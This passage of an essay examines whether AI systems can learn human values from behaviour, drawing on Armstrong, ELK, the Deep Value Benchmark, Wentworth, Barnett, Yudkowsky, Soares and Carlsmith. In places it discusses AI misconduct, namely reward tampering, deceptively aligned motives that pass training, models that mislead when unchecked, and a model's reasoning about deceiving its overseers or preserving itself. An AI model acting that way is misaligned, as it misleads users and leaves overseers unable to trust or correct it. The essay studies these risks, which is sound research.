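The conclusion still depends heavily on the assumption. A machine that was 70% confident that she does the opposite of what she prefers would have drawn the reverse conclusion from the same evidence. And the seemingly sensible assumption gives the wrong answer if she omits the risks because she forgets them. The developer could add that people in a hurry often leave out things they would want to include, which is more specific but still about people in general. But if the developer adds that omitting a fund's risks is always a mistake, the assumption already contains the value and the machine has nothing left to learn.

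The practical question is how much information a developer has to supply beyond the examples. Armstrong is fairly pessimistic. He grants that a couple of bits would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but other pairs almost as bad would remain, and by the time the developer had excluded those too, they would more or less have written out the correct pair by hand. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, he suggests an easier approach. If an AI understands human concepts well enough, it might be enough to give it a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the findings as roughly true. The developer would then supply a great deal of information about human error without having to state what anyone values.

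An AI could also rely on what people say about their own lives, but this too involves an assumption. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed that an AI first learn how people want their lives to go and only then work out the rest of their values. A reply objected that this treats everything people do as possibly mistaken except their statements about how they want to live, which can also be mistaken. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but some might be better off if they let an AI argue with them about their values.

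I therefore think the weaker form of the criterion version is established, which says that a learner cannot infer values from behaviour without a standard from outside the data. But that standard can be an assumption about how people act on their values, without specifying what those values are. For example, a child can grow up assuming that adults mostly do what they want without having been born with her parents' values.

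### Extending a concept to new cases

Perhaps developers could avoid the problem by teaching an AI factual concepts and leaving the value judgements to people. This is part of the appeal of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. It considers an AI that predicts the results of a plan and could show people a future that looks good but is bad. If the AI could be made to answer factual questions honestly, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, people could use the answers to decide for themselves.

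In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Robert Miles argues that limiting a training set to factual questions and correct answers does not remove the need to teach values. The plans an AI proposes may lead to situations so strange that the concepts in those questions no longer clearly apply. People would then revise or extend their concepts, and Miles claims that how they do so depends on what they value. The training set leaves values out on purpose, so it cannot teach the AI how people would make these changes.

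A discussion of the follow-up piece, *Implications of automated ontology identification*, includes a test case in which a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks normal, but the dog can no longer digest any food on Earth and will starve. Is it healthy? If the diamond in the vault were turned into its mirror image, it would obviously still be the diamond. The change is the same in both cases, and the argument is that only someone who knows what people value in dogs and in diamonds would know that it matters for the dog but not for the diamond.

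I don't think the case shows quite that much. The crystal structure of diamond is its own mirror image, so the change does almost nothing to the stone, whereas it reverses nearly every protein in the dog. An AI that knew this, and had noticed that dogs people call healthy usually go on living, could predict that the mirrored dog would be dead within weeks and so not call it healthy. But the examples would give it no reason to care more about survival than about normal organs. The two went together in every dog it had seen, whereas this one would die and its autopsy would find nothing wrong. At that point, Miles is right that people's interest in living dogs settles how they apply "healthy" to new cases.

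An AI might not need to decide how the word applies to strange cases. One commenter suggested that it could answer "ambiguous" in those cases, and people could then choose plans whose results are clear. This works well for the dog. Ordinary dogs turn around all the time and never become their own mirror images, so a cautious AI could treat the mirrored dog as unfamiliar without knowing anything about what people value. But it would probably also call the mirrored diamond ambiguous, and its users would then pass up a perfectly good plan. An AI this cautious becomes less useful the further its plans depart from ordinary life.

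The follow-up piece tried to turn Miles's claim into a proof. Suppose an algorithm never wrongly answers "yes" and can always settle at least one case beyond its training set. One could add that case to the training set, run the algorithm again, and repeat until it had extended the concept to every case, even though nobody gave it any information about values. The piece treats this as absurd and concludes that no such algorithm exists. Commenters objected that an algorithm cannot gain information by training on its own answers, so repeating the process adds nothing to what the original examples supported. The authors agreed that they had not formally proved impossibility. It remains an open question how much a narrow set of examples reveals about distant cases, though for some concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs, it reveals quite a lot in practice.

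### When a value and a habit of style coincide

In the dog's case, the problem was that two properties always appeared together in the examples. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) deliberately created the same situation in *Deep Value Benchmark* to see which property language models would pick up. In their example, an assistant watches someone repeatedly choose doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. The assistant might learn that the person values making her own informed decisions, or it might learn to recommend family doctors.

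The benchmark pairs a deep value with a shallow preference. The deep values are six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and not harming others, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. The shallow preferences are matters of style, such as formal or informal address. A model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always prefers, say, a harmless and formal AI agent to a just and informal one. It then predicts whether the user would choose a harmless but informal agent, which follows the value, or a just but formal one, which follows the style. Random guessing would follow the value half the time.

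The nine models followed it 30% of the time, across about 105,000 answers. The researchers also tried asking the models to reason step by step before answering, and telling them explicitly to follow the deeper value:

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow the value | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
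| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |

Every rate is below 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Seeing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, which is to be expected because all 40 fit both explanations equally well. The rate varied by value, reaching 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism.

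Nothing in the examples favoured the value over the style, so a low score does not mean that a model reasoned badly from the evidence. The benchmark measures inductive bias, and these models had a bias towards style. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. Their human participants correctly matched descriptions to values and styles 98% of the time, but they had been told which ones to look for, so this result does not show how people would do on the test itself. The newest of the nine models date from April 2025, and the researchers did not fine-tune any of them.

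Even when explicitly told to follow the deeper value, the models did so only a third of the time. Yet when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, the models matched them accurately. They could apparently recognize a value once someone had named it, but had trouble inferring one from a series of choices.

Unlike the adviser's problem, this one can be resolved with one more example. If the user picks a harmless and informal agent over a just and formal one, that choice rules out the preference for formality, whereas no additional observation of the adviser would rule out her evil twin. A developer can therefore fix a confound like this one with better examples, provided that somebody notices it. If every honest fund description in a training set is also formal, the supervisor has to see that honesty and formality are different and look for honest descriptions in casual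 language. The supervisor must be able to recognize the value to do this, but the learner does not have to recognize it in advance.

### Values that nobody has demonstrated

Supervisors cannot anticipate every confound or every situation an AI may face. Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored the theorem about planners and rewards, argued in 2026 that current language models are not equipped for unforeseen situations because they lack "strong generalization". This is his term for the mostly unconscious ability that lets people keep track of what is going on in a new situation and keep pursuing their aims in it. He thinks people first notice that a situation is unfamiliar, then work out which of its features matter, and only then weigh what to do. He says language models are good at the last step but tend to accept whatever description of the situation they are given.

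Armstrong illustrates this with a twist on the story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by producing a plucked chicken. He told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about a listener who grabs one of "his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is not a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model recognized the parallel with Plato and recommended using a plucked bird, but it did not consider that the fellow might already be a plucked bird.

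This is thin evidence, because it is only one prompt and many human readers would also have taken the fellow for a man. One commenter similarly pointed out that people who watched Diogenes saw a chicken, while a model that reads a description gets only a few words. Another thought that language models do generalize worse than people, but that critics exaggerate the gap. AI systems also now prove open conjectures in mathematics, which are unfamiliar problems, and this challenges Armstrong's broad claim.

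Armstrong's argument about values does not depend on the broad claim. A machine can test its beliefs about the world by observation and drop any concept that does not help it predict. It has no such test for values, and people would not want it to drop the concept of a human being because modelling atoms turned out to be more accurate. *Value generalisation theory of change*, part of Armstrong's 2026 series, argues that with unlimited computation and observation a machine could learn every fact, but extending values would still involve moral choices that observation does not supply. Armstrong thinks the problem of values becomes more urgent if models turn out to generalize well about facts. He also treats several familiar alignment failures as cases of this problem. In reward tampering, for example, a system takes control of its own reward signal, which *Value generalisation theory of change*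 describes partly as mistaking information about the reward for the reward itself.

Armstrong's remedy is to give an AI, from the start, an explicit method for extending values to new cases. When a commenter asked how anyone would verify that it worked, Armstrong answered that a good theory of generalization would let developers test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. But that comparison requires a standard, which is Steiner's problem again. The usual standard is what people would say about the new case on reflection, and it is available only for cases that people can understand.

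De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic. He agrees that people care about far more than they ever show. For instance, he has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom. But he is sure that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron whom he has never met would not want one there either, because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone values, such as health. He argues that most of our values serve other values in this way, so a machine could infer the ones it has not observed from the ones it has.

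In his formula, the value of an outcome to a person is what it is worth to her for its own sake plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Miriam regards catching flu as a loss of 100 points and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Her expected loss falls from 20 points to 8, so being vaccinated is worth 12 points to her, even if she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake. A machine given her beliefs and her dislike of flu could work this out before she had ever visited a clinic, but one that had only observed her getting vaccinated might infer that she values vaccination for its own sake.

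The proposal relies on the normative assumption that people value things roughly in line with what they expect those things to lead to. This assumption is plausible and does not refer to scorpions or vaccines, so it supports the view that a standard for learning values need not contain those values. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when someone's values rest on false beliefs, as when a smoker thinks smoking is harmless.

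The method also needs some values to start from. A machine that has learned that a customer wants to protect her savings can infer that she would object to a fund description that hides the risks, even if she has never read one. But she might also object to a misleading description of a fund that made her money. If she minds being misled for its own sake, the machine cannot derive that from her concern for her savings, and has to learn it from someone who has objected to a deception that did no other harm.

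## Knowing what people value and caring about it

A machine could predict exactly which fund descriptions a customer would object to, and understand that she minds being misled in itself, without caring whether it misleads her. According to the motivational version of the bootstrapping objection, more knowledge cannot make the machine care unless it already cares about something that could lead it to share her value.

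### How people come to care

Aristotle discussed the human form of this problem in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He held that people become just by doing just acts, much as they become builders by building. But a person who does just acts would seem to be just already, so it is hard to see how anyone could start. Aristotle answered that someone can do a just act without doing it the way a just person would, like a pupil who writes a correct sentence by luck or with a teacher's help. To act as a just person does, someone must know what they are doing and choose the act for its own sake and from a settled character. Parents and laws can get people to do just acts long before they have the motive, which practice gradually produces.

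A trainee adviser might at first mention a fund's risks only because her manager checks, and a few years later think it wrong to leave them out. She follows her manager's standard before she cares about it herself. Fine-tuning a language model works in roughly the same way. A defender of the objection could reply that the trainee already cared about something that led to candour, namely her manager's approval. That is true, but fine-tuning does not require the model to want approval.

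The philosopher Agnes Callard studies adults who try to acquire a value they do not yet grasp. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class although classical music does little for her. If she only wanted the credits, the class would serve a value she already had, and if she already loved the music, she would have no new value to acquire. Callard argues that the student dimly senses that the music is worth more than she can now hear, and expects to correct that sense as she comes to appreciate the music. In the meantime she may need cruder incentives, such as promising herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony.

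Callard partly concedes the objection, because her student starts with some inkling of the value and some concern for it. But the student's eventual love of music was not contained in that inkling. This route requires more of the learner than Aristotle's does, because the student has to see her present values as inadequate and want better ones. A model would have to do something similar to aspire in Callard's sense, but a supervisor could train it in Aristotle's way even if it had no view of its own values.

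### The genie that knows

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who has long worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that an AI might understand the instruction "be friendly" perfectly and have no interest in following it. His slogan was "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering people who thought a dangerous AI would be easy to make safe. They reasoned that an AI too stupid to understand the instruction would also be too stupid to do much harm, while an AI that did understand it would only need to be told.

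Bensinger's argument depended on the order of events. He imagined programmers writing a goal into a simple "seed" AI, which would then rewrite itself until it was far more intelligent than they were. The resulting AI would know exactly what its programmers had meant. But they would have had to write the goal before the superintelligence existed, so they could not ask it how to build the seed. Once it understood their mistake, it would judge any proposal to change its goal by the goal it already had. He concluded that without some friendliness in the original goal, no later discovery would make the AI friendly.

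This is almost purely the motivational version of the argument, but language models reverse Bensinger's order. Pretraining gives a model a working grasp of words such as "honest" before its developers begin to shape its conduct, and they don't have to persuade it to change. The part of the argument that survives is that a model can know what people value without caring about it. A base model can explain what makes a fund description misleading and also continue a con man's sales pitch.

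### What GPT-4 changed

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the strongest language models, had made one part of the alignment problem, value specification, easier than MIRI expected. Value specification means producing a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A machine that understood human values would not be enough, because it might lie about them or withhold what it knew. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions, and it generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett thought developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to be bad at understanding people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

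To show that MIRI had expected this to be hard, he cited stories its researchers had told. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the device throws the mother out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left so much out. GPT-4 rarely made mistakes like these.

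Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the stories. He had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The wish's complexity mattered, he said, because developers would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, using methods that were unreliable even for something simple. He thought getting it into the AI's predictions was a different and much easier task, which helped only as smooth ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

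Soares objected to Barnett's standard. Knowing that someone should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is not hard. He thought the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that remain good when a very powerful system optimizes for them, and that a person's answers to ethical dilemmas do not contain those concepts. A superintelligence that acted on the conclusions of a slightly wrong model of how people reflect on their values could bring about a very different future.

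Another reply from MIRI's side was that a very short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, yet nobody would expect that to solve alignment. The challenge is fair, but the comparison understates what language models can do. A stranger on the phone is slow and knows almost nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could take in the whole context and check every step, or even be part of the system that makes the decision.

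Both sides made concessions. Barnett accepted that GPT-4 had not solved the separate problem of getting an AI to care about what people value, and that even the problem of specifying those values was not completely solved. MIRI's researchers had already admitted that they had not expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people in science generally. Soares said that careful people could probably specify values indirectly, by describing how to work them out, and that choosing a worthwhile target was less than a fifth of the problem. Bensinger thought that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment, which means getting a trained system to adopt the goal its developers chose.

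The two sides also meant different things by "human values", as one commenter noticed. Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked what they value or would do. Yudkowsky and Soares usually meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought much longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 could report values in the first sense about as well as most people can, but nobody can simply report them in the second sense, because nobody has finished the reflection that would settle them.

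The commenter thought this reflection would take as much originality as scientific discovery, which was well beyond GPT-4. AI systems now prove open conjectures, so originality may no longer be the obstacle, but moral reflection has no equivalent of a proof checker to verify its conclusions.

Barnett replied, rightly, that GPT-4 showed progress on a near-term problem MIRI had called hard. Yudkowsky had recommended that developers begin with AIs for limited tasks, which would not need a complete account of human values. But MIRI's writings had still described it as very difficult to convey a task like "cure cancer" in a way that would keep the AI from killing the patients. GPT-4 seldom needed anyone to spell out such conditions.

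But it was progress against the criterion version of the objection more than the motivational one. A model that can tell a misleading fund description from a fair one as well as most people can is a useful supervisor, because it supplies a standard that the developer did not have to write out, at least for cases that ordinary people could judge. The same model might still write misleading descriptions when nobody was checking.

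### Why motives are harder to correct than beliefs

Bensinger argued that caring is harder than knowing because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI that reasons badly about economics will probably make mistakes in other fields too, so almost any demanding task puts pressure on it to reason better. An AI that does not care about human welfare may be just as good at economics or astrophysics as one that does. Developers therefore get better beliefs as a by-product of training for nearly anything, but they have to train for a particular motive deliberately.

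A commenter objected that in machine learning the training signal corrects the model, and developers choose that signal. If half of a model's training examples penalize dishonest answers, the model is under as much pressure to be honest as to be accurate. As its cruder mistakes disappear, the remaining penalties fall on subtler ones, so training can refine a value the way it refines a skill.

This objection succeeds for behaviour that a supervisor can see, but Bensinger's answer concerned the motives behind that behaviour. Suppose developers want an AI that values making as many diamonds as possible, but the one they train wants to calculate the digits of pi and believes that making diamonds is currently the best way to get what it wants. It makes the same diamonds in training as the intended AI would, so the rewards don't favour the intended one. Similarly, a fund adviser might be motivated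 to write whatever the raters will approve. As long as the raters catch every misleading description, this motive produces the same text as honesty.

A model's good behaviour is still some evidence of what it cares about. Some of Barnett's defenders asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 was "only" predicting what people wanted. A language model acts by producing text, so when it predicts a helpful answer and outputs it, it has also given one. People seem to acquire some of their morals in a similar way, by learning to predict how others will react and then letting those predictions guide them.

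One participant who broadly agreed with Yudkowsky wrote that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the open question is how robustly they care. A robust motive would extend correctly to new situations, persist while the system pursued difficult goals for a long time, and not be overridden by other motives. Researchers can study robustness, unlike whether a model "really" cares, by changing the model's situation and observing what it does.

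### Pointing to a value inside a model of the world

If a model has learned what people value, its developers might be able to build its motives out of that knowledge. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), alignment researcher John Wentworth examined this idea and argued that the hard part is pointing to human values, not learning them. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people would contain everything there is to know about their values, since it could predict whatever they would say or do. But nobody could use it to tell a machine what to pursue without first working out which patterns of molecules make up those values.

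The same is true of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees but doesn't identify them. Yet when researchers look inside neural networks trained on ordinary data, they often find a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction. It keeps the information about a clump of matter that helps predict things far away from it and drops the rest, such as the exact position of each molecule. A network with limited capacity has to summarize the world, and many different networks should therefore arrive at the same summaries.

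Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would represent human values in some similarly simple form. If so, later training on human feedback might use that representation, because it would be an easy way to predict what people reward. He put the chance of this at 10% to 20% if the representation existed. Multiplying the two estimates gives a 7% to 14% chance of alignment by default, and his overall figure for the near term was about 10%.

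*The Pointers Problem* (2020), also by Wentworth, explains why it is hard to specify what the model should learn. People care about things they infer, such as whether a stranger is happy, as well as what they see and hear. They also care about how those things actually are, not only about their own estimates. For example, a customer asking about a fund wants a fair picture of it, not just the feeling of being well informed. If a developer trains the model on her satisfaction, the model learns about her estimate of whether the picture is fair, and a smooth enough deception would satisfy her completely.

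Wentworth's own example is an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People give low ranks to worlds whose news reports show mass graves, but they don't notice unreported killings. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides that go unreported. Yudkowsky's wish-granting device has a similar flaw. Users can press a button if they regret the result, and the device avoids futures in which anyone presses it. When one user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls out of the sky and kills him before he can press it.

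The problem gets stranger when a person's picture of the world is wrong. Someone who believes in ghosts might want them to be happy. An AI that adopts her picture of the world will share her mistakes, but a more accurate picture may contain nothing that her wish is about. Wentworth thinks a solution would have to establish which things in the world, if any, correspond to the concepts in a person's head. He considered this the main conceptual obstacle to alignment.

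A critic replied that people could mostly identify the right concepts to an AI by describing them in English. He thought the remaining problem was motivation. If you talk to an alien until you both agree on exactly what human happiness is, you no longer have trouble pointing to happiness, but the alien may still not care about it. Wentworth answered that even if the AI has the right concept, a developer still has to specify it in a form that training can use, without also rewarding something else.

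The critic's other aliens show how much this form depends on the learner. An alien that already obeys instructions needs only a clear sentence. One that learns from rewards needs well-chosen examples, and if only neurosurgery could change an alien, someone would have to find the right neurons. Fine-tuned language models are a little like the obedient alien. An English description is a usable pointer for them, but only because earlier training inclined them to follow instructions.

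Wentworth later proposed in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky came from their different views on natural abstractions. He would be as pessimistic as Yudkowsky if an advanced AI's concepts were so alien that nobody could translate human concepts into them, which he thought had a 10% to 20% chance of being true.

Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons much like ours, because electrons are part of the environment. He expected larger differences for concepts whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. For example, people call something "easy to understand" partly because of how little effort it takes them, and an AI might have nothing like effort. He thought this group included human values and corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction.

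Language models are a difficult case for this argument. They learn from human writing, and predicting what people will write about a confusing contract requires some notion of what people find confusing. That concept depends on how human minds work, but those minds are part of the environment the model has to predict. Still, a representation good enough to predict people may have nothing to do with the model's own aims. Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether developers could reliably point an AI at a concept even if it had the right one. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed much about this, because he did not expect ordinary training to do it reliably either.

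### From available to likelier

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic shortly after writing his essay on the subject, accepts that a model can know what honesty is without being motivated by it. But pretraining gives models concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before most of the training that shapes their conduct, and he argues that this makes those concepts more likely to structure the models' motives.

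He contrasts this with natural selection, the usual example of a training process that failed to instil the standard it selected for. Selection favoured whatever increased inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that people pass on, directly or through relatives. It could not have made people care about fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. Instead it gave them desires for things that usually increased fitness, such as sex and sweet food. Once people invented contraceptives and confectionery, they could satisfy those desires without increasing their fitness. A language model has the concept of honesty from the start, so training could in principle attach its motives to honesty itself.

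As Soares's remark about contraceptives suggests, learning about fitness later did not make people want to maximize it. This is compatible with Carlsmith's argument, which concerns concepts that are present while motives are forming, because people already had their desires by the time they acquired the concept of fitness. The contrast therefore supports the view that timing matters, and a developer who wants to apply this should train a model's values before the model has settled on other ones.

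The step from "available" to "likelier" is sound, but it leaves a lot open, as an invented example shows. Suppose raters correctly flag misleading fund descriptions, except that they miss the beautifully written ones, which make up one description in 50. The learner is comparing two rules, one to avoid whatever misleads and the other to avoid whatever the raters would flag. It assumes that one label in ten is wrong, so each missed description multiplies the odds of the second rule over the first by nine.

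| What the learner had before training | Initial odds in favour of the honest rule | Missed descriptions needed to reverse them | Labels this takes on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept of misleading, but no good model of the raters | 1,000,000 to 1 | 7 | 350 |
| Both | 8 to 1 | 1 | 50 |

In the first row, having the concept of misleading gives the honest rule a large head start. Six missed descriptions multiply the odds for the raters' rule by about 530,000, which is not quite enough to overcome it. A seventh raises that to about 4.8 million, which is enough. If training stops after 200 labels, the learner will probably still hold the honest rule. Wentworth hoped for a window like this, in which the data are good enough to lead a learner to human values but not good enough to reveal exactly how people collected the data. He warned that the window might not exist.

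The second row may be closer to the position of a real language model. Pretraining on human text also teaches it what impresses people, what they fail to notice, and how someone sounds when trying to please a reviewer. All these concepts are available early too, so Carlsmith's argument makes each of them likelier as well. Honesty gains on rules that no human has a word for, but it gains much less on its closest human rivals. (A network trained by gradient descent does not calculate odds in this way, but it too can prefer a rule that is easy to express in features it already has.)

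Carlsmith also notes that fairly simple training has so far produced assistants that usually behave well, including in many situations unlike those they were trained on. When they have misbehaved, it has mostly been for reasons people can recognize, such as finishing a task or preserving themselves. He complains that some pessimists count every strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard but do not count uneventful conversations as evidence that it is easy.

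That complaint is reasonable, but he acknowledges that researchers who find human-like concepts inside models were often looking for them. He finds it quite plausible that models' motives would prove strange if anyone fully understood them. He was unsettled by records of one OpenAI model's private reasoning, which mixed thoughts about whether to deceive its overseers with repeated phrases that made no obvious sense.

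### How exact the motive has to be

In *If AIs are trained on human data*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human text makes AIs likelier to care about human concepts, but say this "doesn't help much". They compare this to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, instead of the works of Shakespeare, and correcting their typing errors. The monkeys' chances improve astronomically, but they will still fail.

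Yudkowsky and Soares's case is strongest if one grants Carlsmith nearly everything, including that human concepts shape a model's motives. A motive can involve the concept of kindness without being kindness, just as a flatterer can understand very well what pleases people without caring about them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's behaviour to come from many internal drives that happen to balance in training, and they expect that balance to shift as the AI becomes much more intelligent and enters unfamiliar situations. A superintelligence would then use its enormous power to push the world towards whatever best satisfied those drives, and almost none of the possible outcomes would be good for people. On this view, caring about something close to human values is not enough, because intense optimization magnifies small differences.

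The comparison with monkeys is partly unfair because monkeys type at random, whereas a supervisor corrects a model many thousands of times during training. The chance of success therefore doesn't depend only on how briefly the target can be described. But the supervisor can correct only the mistakes that show up in training, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about mistakes that show up later.

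Carlsmith does not dispute that long-term goals have to be almost exactly right if a system will optimize for them without limit, but he denies that developers need to build such a system. They can aim instead for AIs that follow instructions and refuse options such as deceiving their users, resisting shutdown or seizing power. The motives that matter for this apply to actions rather than to the long-term future. An honest person, for example, declines to tell a lie even if telling it would prevent five others.

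He thinks motives of this kind tolerate more error, and compares them to image classification. A network can have a concept of a cat that is rather unlike a human's, and misclassify carefully designed images, but still label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly. But if someone searched for the image that the network scores as most cat-like, the result might not look like a cat.

Similarly, suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", Carlsmith's name for a slightly different concept that agrees with honesty throughout training. The second AI might also behave honestly in the unfamiliar situations that matter, just as two people can disagree about whether some contrived case counts as a lie and both be trustworthy.

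The concept has to be accurate in more cases if the AI is also searching hard for ways to achieve something else. Suppose that, because of errors in schmonesty, 1% of the fund descriptions a model writes are misleading but pass its own check. If it writes and sends one description, the customer gets a misleading one 1% of the time. Now suppose it writes many, sends whichever passing draft would sell best, and the misleading ones always sell better. With 100 drafts, the customer gets a misleading description 63% of the time, and with 1,000 drafts it is almost certain. The model's concept of honesty is the same in each case, but the more drafts it searches through, the more likely it is to send a misleading one.

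Carlsmith recognizes this difficulty, which the field calls the nearest unblocked neighbour. An AI that will not lie but badly wants some result may find a damaging way to get it that does not count as lying. Giving the prohibition more weight helps only up to a point, because an AI that avoids even the slightest chance of dishonesty would be of little use. Carlsmith would also limit what AIs can do, so that their motives are not the only safeguard. He thinks relying on very capable AIs with alien motives would be extremely dangerous.

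Even so, his reply exposes a gap in the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even if an AI's motives will differ from people's in some situations, they may not differ catastrophically in the situations it actually meets. That depends on how far those situations are from its training and how hard it searches. Carlsmith's standard seems right for systems that work on limited tasks under supervision, but the case for Yudkowsky and Soares's standard gets stronger as an AI gains more freedom to choose its own means.

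### What recognition contributes

Recognizing a value isn't enough to make someone act on it. Con artists can recognize what people value and still cheat them. Good behaviour also doesn't always require recognizing the value behind it. Breeders made dogs gentle with children without first giving them a concept of gentleness, and a model could learn to mention risks in every fund description without knowing why customers want to hear about them. But a disposition like that depends on the cues present in training. If a fund misleads people through its name or the scale of a graph, a model that has only learned to mention risks will pass the misleading information along. To act reliably on a value in cases it wasn't trained on, a model has to be able to recognize those cases.

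This requirement does not support the objection, because the model needs to recognize what people value by the time it acts, not before its training starts. In Aristotle's account, a pupil comes to understand justice and to care about it during the same years of practice. Likewise, the same examples could teach a model which omissions mislead people and give it a tendency to avoid them.

Already being able to recognize a value still helps a learner acquire it. The supervisor has less to convey, and a motive can attach to the value itself instead of something that merely accompanies it. The arguments on both sides are compatible with a large effect or a small one, so finding out how much it helps requires experiments that change a model's dispositions. But a model that can recognize a misleading description can usually also tell when its raters would miss one. The better the model understands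 people, the more the result depends on which of these two abilities its training rewards.

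## Measuring whether training elicits or teaches

Imagine two language models that learn to sort fund descriptions into misleading and fair. Training raises the accuracy of both from 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The informed model could already recognize a false impression and only had to learn that this was what the labels marked, so training elicited its competence. Training taught the competence to the uninformed model, which had to learn from the labels what makes a description misleading.

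One way to tell elicitation from teaching is to test the model more thoroughly before training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that an ordinary test can miss a behaviour that a model shows only occasionally. They call everything a model can practically produce with limited sampling and computation its "accessible support". Training that makes those behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that adds new ones is creation. The training method does not settle which one happened, because fine-tuning on examples can supply solutions that the model would never have found, while reinforcement learning may only make its rare successes common.

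Li and Liu's test checks whether the untrained model already produces the behaviour when sampled more times. If it does, even a huge rise in the score may be elicitation. The test is less informative for behaviours at the end of a long chain of unlikely steps, which a model may reach only with search, tools or feedback along the way. The result also depends on sample size. A behaviour with a 1% chance per attempt won't appear in 50 attempts about 60% of the time.

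Sampling also cannot distinguish eliciting from teaching in the two models that sort fund descriptions, because a model that guesses at random between two possible answers will soon give the right one. It is better to measure how much information each model needed from the labels.

### Counting bits

Researchers can measure how well a language model predicts the correct label by its loss, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, 87% gives 0.2 bits, and 93% gives 0.1 bits.

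Excess description length (EDL), the measure that Donoway and colleagues propose, adds up these losses during the model's first pass through the training examples. For *n* examples,

EDL = (ℓ<sub>1</sub> − *L*) + (ℓ<sub>2</sub> − *L*) + … + (ℓ<sub>*n*</sub> − *L*)

Here ℓ<sub>1</sub> is the loss on the first label before the model trains on it, ℓ<sub>2</sub> is the loss on the second label after the model has trained on the first, and so on. *L* is the final model's average loss on new examples from the same source. Each term is the model's loss at that point in training minus the final model's average loss.

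Suppose the informed model's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and then to a final 0.1 within three examples, while the uninformed model's loss falls evenly from 1.0 to 0.1 over 1,000 examples:

| | Informed model | Uninformed model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 3 | 1,000 |
| Average loss before each update | 0.43 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Total of those losses | 1.3 bits | 550 bits |
| Final loss times number of labels | 0.3 bits | 100 bits |
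| **EDL** | **1 bit** | **450 bits** |

The models start and finish with the same loss, but the uninformed one absorbs 450 times as much information. The difference does not come from giving the uninformed model more labels, because if the informed model trained on another 997 labels and its loss stayed at 0.1, each label would add 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 bits, and its EDL would still be 1 bit.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a story about a sender and a receiver. Alice has the fund descriptions and their labels, while Bob has only the descriptions. They have identical copies of the untrained model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice wants Bob to have her trained model, but sending billions of weights would take a lot of bits, so she sends the labels one at a time. She uses a code based on the model's current predictions, in which an expected label takes few bits and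 a surprising one takes many. After each label, both update their copies in the same way, so the copies stay identical and later labels usually take fewer bits.

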